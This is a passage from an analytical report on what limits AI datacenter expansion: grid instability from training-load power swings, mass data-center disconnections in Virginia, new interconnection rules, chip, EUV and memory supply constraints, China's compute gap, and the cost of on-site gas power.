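Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) published measurements of these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. They work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely see. During a large training job on H100 servers, GPU power repeatedly jumped between near-maximum and near-idle levels, in cycles lasting from a second or less to tens of seconds. Most of the energy in these fluctuations was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

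The frequency matters because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, as a playground swing does, and small pushes timed to match them can build up a large movement. In the simplest model, a push repeated at the natural frequency causes 1/(2ζ) times as much movement as the same push held steady, where the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the movement dies away. At a damping ratio of 5 percent, the movement is ten times as large.

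Choukse and colleagues list three ranges to avoid:

- Below 1 hertz, regions joined by long transmission lines can swing against each other.
- From 1 to 2.5 hertz, generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants can do so.
- From 7 to more than 100 hertz, the long shaft of a turbine and generator can twist back and forth, which may crack it.

The measured swings overlap the first two ranges. The paper also warns about damage to shafts, but its figures show that the frequencies that could cause this are higher than most of those the researchers recorded. However, sudden jumps in power contain some faster components, and a different training job could swing at different frequencies.

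In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of the slow kind when its output swung by about 200 MW. The oscillation grew quickly, roughly leveled off, and stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. It caused no serious disruption. A gigawatt training site could swing by more than 200 MW, and could keep doing so for weeks rather than minutes.

In the gloomiest assessment, *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) write that the worst case is a blackout for millions of Americans. Choukse and colleagues say that several utilities have documented effects from synchronized computing, but describe no outage caused by swings in training load. The risk is serious enough for utilities to limit how fast and how far a site's power draw may change, and companies already have several ways to meet those limits.

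### Three ways to smooth the swings

Choukse and colleagues compared a software remedy, a feature built into the chip and energy storage in the rack.

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software (a program called Firefly) | Runs filler calculations whenever a GPU's activity drops | Slows training by up to 5 percent; wastes energy; a fault in the filler can crash the training job |
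| Chip feature (Nvidia's GB200) | Limits how fast power can rise or fall and keeps the GPU above a set minimum | Wastes energy; can't remove the last 20 percent of the swing; wears out |
| Energy storage in the rack | Charges while the GPUs exchange results and discharges while they calculate | Costs money and space; would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a job |

Firefly needs no new hardware. It checks each GPU's activity about every millisecond, which uses a considerable number of CPU cores, and it can raise the chip's power draw to its rated maximum. Using it in the cloud requires the customer and the provider to cooperate closely, because customers usually control their GPUs directly.

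The chip feature is more reliable. The researchers tested it on GB200 hardware with a simple on-off workload and a minimum of 65 percent of rated power. They then simulated its effect on the power pattern from the real H100 job, this time with a minimum of 90 percent, the highest the chip allows. The simulated job used 10.5 percent more energy. Since the GPUs can briefly exceed their rated power by 10 percent, a variation of at least 20 percent of rated power remains. A 100 MW job could therefore not meet a utility's 10 MW limit on variation.

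An owner with a choice should prefer burning extra power on filler work to slowing down the training, because the power costs much less. In Epoch AI's cost model, a site with 1 GW of IT power spends $0.6 billion a year on electricity, so using 10.5 percent more would add at most about $63 million. A 5 percent slowdown would waste 5 percent of the site's total yearly cost of $8.5 billion, or about $425 million. The filler work also fits into the dips in power use, so it doesn't raise the site's peak demand.

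The chip feature's lifespan is less certain. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected lifespan reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but wanted to see how the feature held up in real use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the lifespan of the smoothing built into newer Nvidia racks at only one to two years, depending on use. Oracle had a reason to stress this weakness, because it was explaining why it had written its own software. A company that trains models constantly should still plan on the shorter figure.

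Storage wastes the least energy and can also lower the site's peak demand. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, the battery's charge moved by only a few percentage points during training because each swing was so short. The start and end of a job are harder for storage to smooth, because the power draw changes by the full amount and stays at the new level. They recommend using storage for the repeated swings and GPU controls for the start and end, with a monitoring system that can slow or disconnect machines if the draw still swings at a dangerous frequency.

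Nvidia has since taken a similar approach. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes how the company's GB300 racks limit how quickly their power draw rises, store energy and have the GPUs deliberately use power. Managing the swings therefore looks like an engineering cost that large companies can afford, although older sites will need extra equipment or software.

### The Virginia disconnections

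Identical settings can also make many data centers disconnect from the grid at once, which has happened several times. Utilities had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had much less experience with losing a comparable amount of demand, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage instead of lowering them.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends of the line disconnected it and then tried several times to reconnect it. Utilities commonly set up lines this way because many faults clear on their own. This one didn't, and the attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

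About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centers. Their own controls had moved them to backup power; the utility's equipment hadn't disconnected any of them. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising it.

NERC traced most of the loss to a counting rule in the data centers' controls. A UPS normally carries the computers through a short dip and returns them to the grid almost immediately. But many sites also count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation.

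The dips on July 10 came at roughly 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid, and it didn't return for hours. The utility's rule for retrying the line and the data centers' rules for leaving a supply that kept failing were each sensible, but nobody had checked how they would work together.

Another 1,500 MW of demand dropped off in the same area in February 2025. At 7:56 on the morning of July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took out a 230,000-volt line, and about 3,800 MW of demand disconnected, the largest such event in PJM's history. According to PJM, 2,970 MW disconnected first. That raised the voltage, which caused data centers drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (The two waves add up to more than the net drop in PJM's total demand, which fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.) Operators restored the balance between supply and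 demand within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

The second wave is the most worrying part, because it shows that some data centers disconnecting from the grid can cause others to disconnect. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites, and nearly two-fifths of that demand disappeared after a fault that the grid's own protection had handled correctly.

Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in the Power Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that sites disconnect together because companies copied reference designs from campus to campus. Each setting makes sense for its own building, since switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing a rack costs a great deal, but it becomes dangerous when thousands of devices respond the same way. Sites with different settings would at least disconnect at different times, but it would be better for them to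 stay connected through short faults.

### Rules for staying connected

Engineers call the ability to stay connected during a grid disturbance "ride-through". Wind and solar farms once had a similar problem, because their electronics disconnected during minor disturbances. Grid operators first issued voluntary guidelines and later made ride-through mandatory.

Data centers are following the same path, but faster. NERC sent recommendations to the industry in 2025, with responses due in January 2026, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. In May 2026, it issued a stronger alert listing essential actions. On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards. The first set is due by December 31, 2026, but won't include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027.

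On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve its own voltage and frequency rules for computing sites of 50 MW or more, to take effect on January 16, 2027 (PJM, 2026). New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year to do so. PJM expects to add up to 30 GW of these sites by 2030, three times what it serves now.

One year may be too short for some owners. Savalia writes that part of the work is adjusting settings, but that some sites need new firmware or design changes that take several years, and others can't currently ride through faults. Savalia also wants utilities to publish how often they retry a failed line, so that data centers can choose settings to match.

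Texas already has a ride-through rule, which the state's utility commission approved on July 9, 2026, and which took effect on August 1. ERCOT tells planners to assume that a site will disconnect whenever the voltage falls below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, until the site proves that it can do better. That assumption is stricter than what happened in Virginia in 2024, where the first dip was deep and long enough to meet this threshold but most of the lasting loss of load came at the third. A site that planners expect to disconnect may be harder to connect to the grid, so owners have an incentive to test their equipment and share the results.

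### Rules for connecting large sites in late 2026

Federal rules on who may connect to the grid, how quickly, and who pays are changing too. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider standard rules for customers above 20 MW. The questions on FERC's page for the case included whether flexible customers could get their connection studies done in 60 days and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the upgrades they need.

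States and local utilities had traditionally handled customer connections, while FERC dealt with power plants and interstate transmission. According to the law firm White & Case, the Energy Department claimed that FERC also has authority over large customers that connect directly to interstate transmission lines.

FERC began with individual regions. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers located beside power plants. In January 2026 it approved a special process for very large customers in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central United States. FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) refers to both decisions.

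On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to defend their existing rules or propose better ones. It had provisionally found that the existing rules were probably unfair because they lacked clear procedures for large customers. *Show Cause for Large Loads Conceptual Approach* (2026), by PJM's Donnie Bielak, summarizes FERC's demands, which include a defined application and study process, a way to charge large customers for the new transmission they need, and a service for customers who can reduce their power use. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that ordering each operator to act separately tends to produce less litigation than a single national rule. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's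 data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

All six responded with proposals in mid-November. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers*, an investment newsletter, describes several of them:

- PJM would study power plants and large customers together in one year. It would also offer faster service to customers who can cut their draw within five minutes, and suspend them for 120 days if they fail to do so once.
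- MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, would charge a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000. Applicants would have to pay for the upgrades even if they never built the site.
- SPP would limit the share of upgrades that the whole region pays for to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less.

Any site larger than 50 MW reaches SPP's $25 million limit. For a gigawatt site, the limit is only $25,000 per megawatt, so its owner could face a large bill. MISO's fee is tiny compared with the roughly $30 billion that a gigawatt costs to build. The fee might discourage someone with no land or customer from applying in ten places, but the obligation to pay for upgrades should be a much stronger deterrent.

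FERC still has to rule on these proposals. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Some of the customers PJM means to help oppose its plan. John Miller, who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that a combined queue would slow down both new power plants and new customers. A joint study can show where a new plant and a new data center would reduce each other's need for upgrades, but if one project drops out, engineers may have to redo the results for the others. PJM's target of halving the time is therefore still untested.

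Most of Texas is outside this process because its grid is largely separate from those of other states and FERC has little authority over it. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in Texas. This should help ERCOT identify duplicates among the more than 230 GW of requests it had in January 2026. The law also allows ERCOT to have these sites cut off in an emergency before it resorts to wider blackouts.

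### Is demand growing ten times as fast as the grid?

A popular statistic seems to settle the whole question. Power to American data centers has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2 percent, according to the insurance broker Howden, whose analysis Arshad reports. The two percentages describe things of very different sizes. Data centers took about 5 percent of the grid's capacity in 2025, so it helps to set that capacity at 100 units and the data centers' share at 5:

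- Since 2000, 19 percent a year means growth of 1.19^25 ≈ 77 times. Data centers went from less than 0.1 units to 5.
- Over the same years, 2 percent means growth of 1.02^25 ≈ 1.6 times. The grid went from 61 units to 100.

The grid therefore added 39 units while data centers added about 5, roughly an eighth as much. Data centers' 19 percent growth rate is so high partly because they started from a very small base.

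The comparison is more worrying for the future. At the same rates, data centers would need another 0.95 units in the next year, and the grid would add 2. Gramlich estimates that data centers cause about half of the growth in demand, and electric cars, heating and factories cause the rest. Total demand would then grow by about 1.9 units, nearly as much as capacity. By about 2030, data centers alone would need all of the grid's yearly growth.

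Howden calculates that if data centers stayed at 5 percent of the grid until 2030, they would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 GW, from other sources, which it considers unlikely. Those figures imply total demand of about 190 GW, almost twice the 100 GW that Ostrovsky's extrapolation gives for American AI capacity. Even allowing for data centers that do no AI work, Howden's case is near the top of the range.

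The 2 percent may also overstate how much the grid can help. A new solar farm adds its full nameplate capacity to the total but produces nothing on a winter evening. Capacity added in one state doesn't help a data center in another if the transmission lines between them are full. A developer choosing a site learns more from the local utility's study than from either national growth rate.

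## The view that chip manufacturing sets the pace

Dylan Patel expects chips to limit AI capacity more than electricity does. He agrees that powering new data centers is hard, but he expects companies to manage it because they can buy power in many forms. His firm tracks more than 16 manufacturers of gas-fueled generating equipment alone. But only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so Patel expects those machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029.

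Part of his argument is that fabs (chip factories) take longer to build than data centers. A fab takes two to three years, whereas Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. For a while, chipmakers could meet AI demand by switching production from phone and PC chips. Little of that capacity is left to switch, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, and the memory maker SK Hynix.

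Producing twice as many racks takes twice as many chips, and a leading fab is much harder to replicate than a data hall.

### How an AI chip is made

A fab builds chips' circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, in thousands of steps that add and remove thin layers of material. Lithography sets the pattern of each layer. A machine uses light to project the pattern of a stencil, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps add or remove material according to that pattern.

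A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process (the name of a generation, not a measurement) goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, according to Patel. About 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength makes the finest lines possible. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers.

In ASML's EUV tools, a laser hits droplets of tin three times to make them emit EUV light. About 18 mirrors, whose most important supplier is the German company Carl Zeiss, then guide the light to the wafer. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and each has to stay within about a nanometer of its intended position. ASML builds and tests the tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months. A tool costs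 $300 million to $400 million, and Patel estimates that it depends on more than ten thousand suppliers.

ASML makes only about 70 EUV lithography machines a year. Each needs 18 mirrors, or about 1,260 in total, so Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, can't spread the cost of a new production line over millions of identical parts, as a solar panel maker can.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs. In the final stage, called packaging, a manufacturer mounts the HBM and the logic chips (the ones that calculate) side by side on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging capacity was the main shortage a couple of years ago, but packaging is much simpler than making the wafers, and manufacturers added more capacity.

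### From EUV tools to gigawatts

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin generation takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. He converts these into EUV tools as follows:

- 55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million exposures for the 3-nanometer logic.
- The other logic wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million.
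- A tool that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year.
- 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 tools, which he rounds up to 3.5.
- 700 tools ÷ 3.5 tools per gigawatt = 200 GW a year.

The 700 tools are his estimate for the end of the decade. In March 2026 chipmakers had 250 to 300, and he expected ASML to ship 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030. If shipments grow steadily between 2027 and 2030, ASML will add about 430 tools over the five years, for a total of 680 to 730. But tools delivered during 2030 can't work for the whole year. Without them, the total is 580 to 630 tools, or about 165 to 180 GW. The 200 GW figure therefore better describes the yearly rate at the end of 2030 than the output of that year.

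Patel is counting IT power. Facility power would be 20 to 30 percent higher, so 200 GW of chips would need sites of 240 to 260 GW.

As Patel points out, the ceiling also assumes that every tool makes AI chips. Some will make chips for phones and PCs. Altman's gigawatt a week would take 26 percent of the total. On the other hand, Patel ignores future improvements in the tools, whose capabilities have more than doubled since the first ones went into mass production.

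The 55,000 wafers are harder to check. A wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size an EUV tool can print, 26 by 33 millimeters, and a Rubin GPU contains two chips of about that size. Foxconn's 3,557 racks per gigawatt hold 256,000 GPUs. If Foxconn was counting facility power, that is about 333,000 GPUs per gigawatt of IT power. The main chips for these GPUs would fit on 8,500 to 11,000 wafers if every one worked. Defective chips, CPUs and network switches must account for much of the gap between that and 55,000, but Patel gives no breakdown. If the real number of wafers were half of his, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 EUV tools, and the ceiling would be about 280 GW.

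Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for a limit on chip production. AI chips use roughly one watt per square millimeter. If better cooling let engineers double that, a gigawatt would need about half as many wafers, but Patel guesses that each chip might do only 20 percent more work. By that guess, the limit in gigawatts would double while the world's computing power rose by only 20 percent.

Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why chipmakers couldn't go back to 7-nanometer fabs, which can work without EUV. An A100, made that way, does about a third as many 16-bit calculations per second as a Blackwell chip, and some of the improvement since then came from better design. Dylan Patel replied that the raw speed of one chip is misleading, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and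 about a tenth of that between racks. Chips that each do less work have to pass more data over the slow links. At one common speed of output, he said, Blackwell is about 20 times as productive as the H100's generation on some models.

That example is weaker than it seems, because both generations use the same class of manufacturing process. They differ because of design and networking, and a new 7-nanometer chip could copy some of those features. Patel accepts that companies may turn to older fabs if computing becomes valuable enough. Older fabs could therefore raise the limit on how much computing can be produced, though each unit would cost more and use more electricity.

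### What Patel expects companies to build

In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel forecast how much AI capacity companies will add each year. The table multiplies his figures by 1.25 to convert them to facility power, then adds them to the 30 GW that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025. This assumes he is still counting IT power and that nobody retires old chips.

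| Year | IT power added | Total facility power at year's end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | about 67 GW | 2.2 times |
| 2027 | 50 GW | about 130 GW | 1.9 times |
| 2028 | 70 GW | about 217 GW | 1.7 times |
| 2029 | 90–100 GW | about 335 GW | 1.5 times |

On this forecast, chip shortages slow the growth of AI capacity but don't come close to stopping it. Total capacity passes 327 GW in 2029, a year before the date RAND gives for that figure, and RAND's forecast was the highest of those compared earlier. Even if Patel is right about chip shortages, a company could still need far more electricity than most planners expect.

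His view of the chip supply barely changed between the two interviews. In March he expected about 20 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2026 and said the country had over 70 percent of AI data centers, which together imply a little under 30 GW worldwide. He still expects about 100 EUV tools in 2030. The forecast is well below 200 GW a year because the tools could produce that much only if they made nothing but AI hardware.

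In the later interview, Patel puts more weight on money and politics. At $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 100 GW a year would cost $5 trillion a year. He thinks the total could reach $7 trillion to $10 trillion, because companies would also be paying for the buildings and power plants that later chips will need. He also expects restrictions on data centers and on the release of new models to slow growth. If cost or these restrictions limit growth first, ASML's output won't be the limit in 2030.

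### The memory shortage

Memory is now the most visible shortage. In March 2026 Patel estimated that it would account for about 30 percent, or $180 billion, of the $600 billion that the largest technology companies planned to invest that year.

The shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building fabs. AI models then began to reason at length and work with longer documents, which takes more memory. According to Patel, the added demand took about a year to show up in prices, and manufacturers needed another three to six months to start building. A fab takes two more years, for a total of 39 to 42 months, so he doesn't expect much new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Manufacturers have no finished buildings to put more EUV tools in, so the supply of those tools isn't yet the limit.

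HBM makes the shortage worse for everyone else. A wafer of HBM holds a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so every gigabyte of HBM uses capacity that could have made three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for phones and PCs.

AI companies can't easily switch to ordinary memory, because what they need most is speed. One HBM stack in a Rubin GPU has 2,048 connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

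2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 terabytes a second

Ordinary memory along the same stretch of the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time. That would be acceptable for some AI tasks, but Patel says customers don't want slower models even when they're cheaper.

Phone and PC buyers therefore pay part of the cost of the AI boom. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes of DRAM, which cost Apple up to about $50 at the old price of $3 to $4 a gigabyte and about $150 at the $12 Patel used in March. Flash storage has become more expensive too, and he put the total increase in the cost of parts at about $150 per phone.

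Cheap phones are affected more, because memory is a larger share of their cost and their makers have thinner margins. Patel's analysts reported that the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Oppo were halving their output of low-end and mid-range models. Phone makers once sold 1.4 billion phones a year, and in March the figure was about 1.1 billion. His firm projected that it might fall to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. That would be an unusually steep drop for such a large market, and a forecast made in March deserves some caution.

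He expects PCs to follow the same pattern but gives no sales figures for them. Even if phone sales halved, the memory freed for AI would be less than half of what phones use, because the expensive models that contain the most memory would keep selling.

### Whether money can speed up the fabs

Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean think high prices should solve much of this problem. They calculated in 2025 that TSMC had invested $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity, so its share of that investment was $6 billion a year, which it turned into about $200 billion of revenue. One year of Nvidia's earnings could have paid for TSMC's previous three years of investment. They call this gap a "fab CapEx overhang" (CapEx is capital expenditure, spending on long-lived assets) and warn against underestimating how much supply can respond.

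Dwarkesh Patel later extended the argument to AI companies' revenue. He estimated that $6 billion buys enough fab capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year, and that a gigawatt in use earns $100 billion a year. After five years the first gigawatt has earned for five years, the second for four, and so on:

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

The $100 billion is generous, since Dylan Patel's figure for Anthropic at its best is about half that, which would lower the total to $750 billion. The chips also need data centers, which cost $250 billion for five gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt, so the fab is only about 2 percent of the investment. But the fab's small share supports the objection, because paying three times as much for the fab would raise the total investment by only about 5 percent.

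Dylan Patel agrees that supply will grow but argues that it will take time, because each company in the chain has to be convinced before it expands, and each tends to plan for less than its customer wants. AI companies ask Nvidia for a certain number of chips, Nvidia orders somewhat fewer, and some suppliers further down prepare for perhaps half. According to Patel, Google waited to order many more of its TPUs, and when it asked TSMC for them in 2025, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

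The signal to expand is weakest at the far end of the supply chain. ASML has never raised its prices by more than its tools improved, so the shortage hasn't brought it the extra profit that would normally pay for expansion. Early in 2026, people at Zeiss didn't think they would need to make enough mirrors for 100 tools a year. A few months later they thought they would, but Patel thinks they should plan for more. He says an offer of $10 billion would change Zeiss's plans, but someone would have to do the same for every other company in the chain, and he doesn't expect that to happen by 2028.

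The reply is convincing about the next two years. A fab started today will open around the end of 2028, and the memory shortage has followed this pattern. The objection is stronger for 2030 and later. Ten billion dollars is a fifth of what Patel says a gigawatt costs, and several AI buyers could afford it. His forecast of 100 tools therefore depends on a guess about what executives will decide, as well as on how long the tools' mirrors take to polish. The industry also overcame earlier packaging shortages faster than many people expected, though packaging has a much simpler supply chain.

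### China as a test

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its output has been growing more than ten times as fast, according to Dwarkesh Patel and Dean. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that this electricity supply could help China narrow the gap in AI. If power were the main limit on AI computing, China should be doing well, but US export controls limit which chips and chipmaking tools it can buy.

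Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its capacity. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, which could together supply 286 MW of IT power. Blurred fans and water vapor suggested that three were running. They estimated from Huawei's chip sales that those three held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators and 8,000 older ones.

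That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger may not be the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, which would still be only 11 percent of Colossus 2.

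Horinger's three running buildings have 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and provide about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Abilene's first building, with about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs on 103 MW, provides about 1,200 per megawatt. Huawei would need about 2.4 GW to match Colossus 2 with the hardware at Horinger.

China could find 2.4 GW of power, but finding the chips would be much harder. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centers in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States. Huawei's entire output for 2026 wouldn't fill one data center the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will sell the equivalent of 23 million.

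Huawei's main shortage is HBM. According to Epoch AI, only about 240,000 of this year's accelerators will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The logic chips are also a problem because, without EUV tools, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does.

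Chinese buyers want more AI chips than Huawei can make, so the company has put off selling them abroad, according to Shilov (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest accelerators at a planned gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. That is at least half of the 320,000 chips of this type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

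There is less evidence of finished, powered halls standing empty for lack of chips. About 76 percent of the racks in Horinger's data center zone are reportedly occupied. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026), from a newsletter on Chinese data center companies, reports that halls take 12 months to fill and that VNET has 330 MW not yet in use. Customers are probably still moving into part of that space. Everlyn and colleagues call it a lazy assumption that China's data centers are empty. According to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), one executive said at a Shanghai conference in November 2026 that surpluses and shortages of computing power coexist. An idle machine of the wrong type or in the wrong region doesn't help a company that needs the newest chips.

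Even some Chinese projects are waiting for the grid. Only 13.6 percent of China Mobile's AI projects for 2026 were running by November. Sean (2026), in *China Mobile AI Cards*, says substations rather than servers held up the rest.

The comparison between China and the United States isn't a clean test of the chip argument because, as Patel points out, American investors have also been much more willing to fund AI companies. Still, China has over 40 percent as much data center capacity as the United States but receives less than a tenth of the world's new AI computing, measured in watts, while the United States gets about 70 percent. A shortage of buildings or electricity can't explain a gap that large.

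The next few years should provide a better test, as new Chinese fabs open. Patel expects China to add 5 to 10 GW of domestically made chips in 2028. He thinks 50 GW of new capacity in 2029, including foreign chips, is reasonable, though he equates it to only about 20 GW of American hardware. Epoch AI is more doubtful, estimating that Huawei's computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM.

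## Whether money can buy power faster than the grid delivers it

Dylan Patel assumes in his forecast that companies will find electricity for the chips the fabs can make, because they can pay far more for it than ordinary customers do. Anson Ho and three colleagues similarly argue in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky likewise reasons that an operator that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too.

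CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the opposite premise, that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

Permits, pipelines and turbine factories all take time. Critics doubt that AI companies can shorten those waits much at any price, though they don't dispute that the companies have the money.

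### What a month of waiting costs

A large, efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity. Dylan Patel says a data center could pay as much as $3,500 and see its total costs rise only slightly. With cooling and losses, a gigawatt of IT power needs up to 1.3 GW of generation. The premium works out as follows:

- ($3,500 − $1,500) × 1.3 million kW = $2.6 billion.
- A gigawatt of compute rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, or about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a month.
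- The premium therefore equals 2.4 to 3.1 months of rent.

If rents rose to $15 billion a year, the premium would equal about two months' rent. So a builder should pay for the expensive generators if they bring the site into service two or three months sooner. The premium also adds little to the hourly cost of each GPU. An H100 and its share of everything else on the site need about 1.3 kW, so the premium is $2,600 per GPU. Over five years, that adds 6 cents an hour to a total cost of about $1.40.

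This calculation leaves out fuel and maintenance, which cost more for small generators than for large ones. Epoch AI's model implies that a site with 1 GW of IT power uses about 7.2 TWh a year. If on-site power cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, the owner would pay an extra $0.7 billion a year. That is less than a month's rent, but the owner would pay it every year until the grid connection arrives.

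A bigger problem is that the rent isn't all profit. A company loses the full rent if it already has its chips and they sit idle, but if it can postpone buying them, it also postpones most of its costs and loses only the profit. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, which leaves $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion of the annual rent as profit. At that rate, the premium takes 7 to 21 months to pay back. Grid connections can take longer than that, so expensive generators may still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

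Time is worth more to a company that sells a popular AI model. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the revenue from a gigawatt at up to $100 billion a year, with a gross margin of at least 90 percent. A power plant of that size costs about $5 billion, so it would pay for itself in 20 days. With half the revenue, which is closer to Patel's figure for Anthropic at its best, it would take about 40 days. Few other companies earn nearly that much from their chips.

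### Large gas turbines and their backlog

The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants. A gas turbine drives one generator, and its hot exhaust makes steam for a second turbine. The best of these plants turn more than 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. Only three companies make the large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi.

Buyers now wait four to seven years for a new turbine, depending on the model, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The shortest delivery time from a manufacturer in the paper is 36 months. Once the turbine arrives, building and testing a large plant takes about two more years.

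Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean think higher prices could shorten the turbine backlog. They calculated in 2025 that the three turbine manufacturers expected to earn $100 billion from turbines over five years, for about 100 GW of capacity. The manufacturers were investing about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If AI companies paid twice the price, the extra $100 billion would cover that investment for 20 years. Doubling the cost of power generation would raise a data center's total cost by only about 7 percent.

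But turbine makers have reason to be careful about expanding. In the early 2000s they enlarged their factories because electricity demand seemed about to soar. Demand collapsed, and the unused capacity almost bankrupted them. A new factory needs decades of orders to pay for itself, while AI companies mostly want turbines in the next few years, so the buyers would have to cover that risk in advance.

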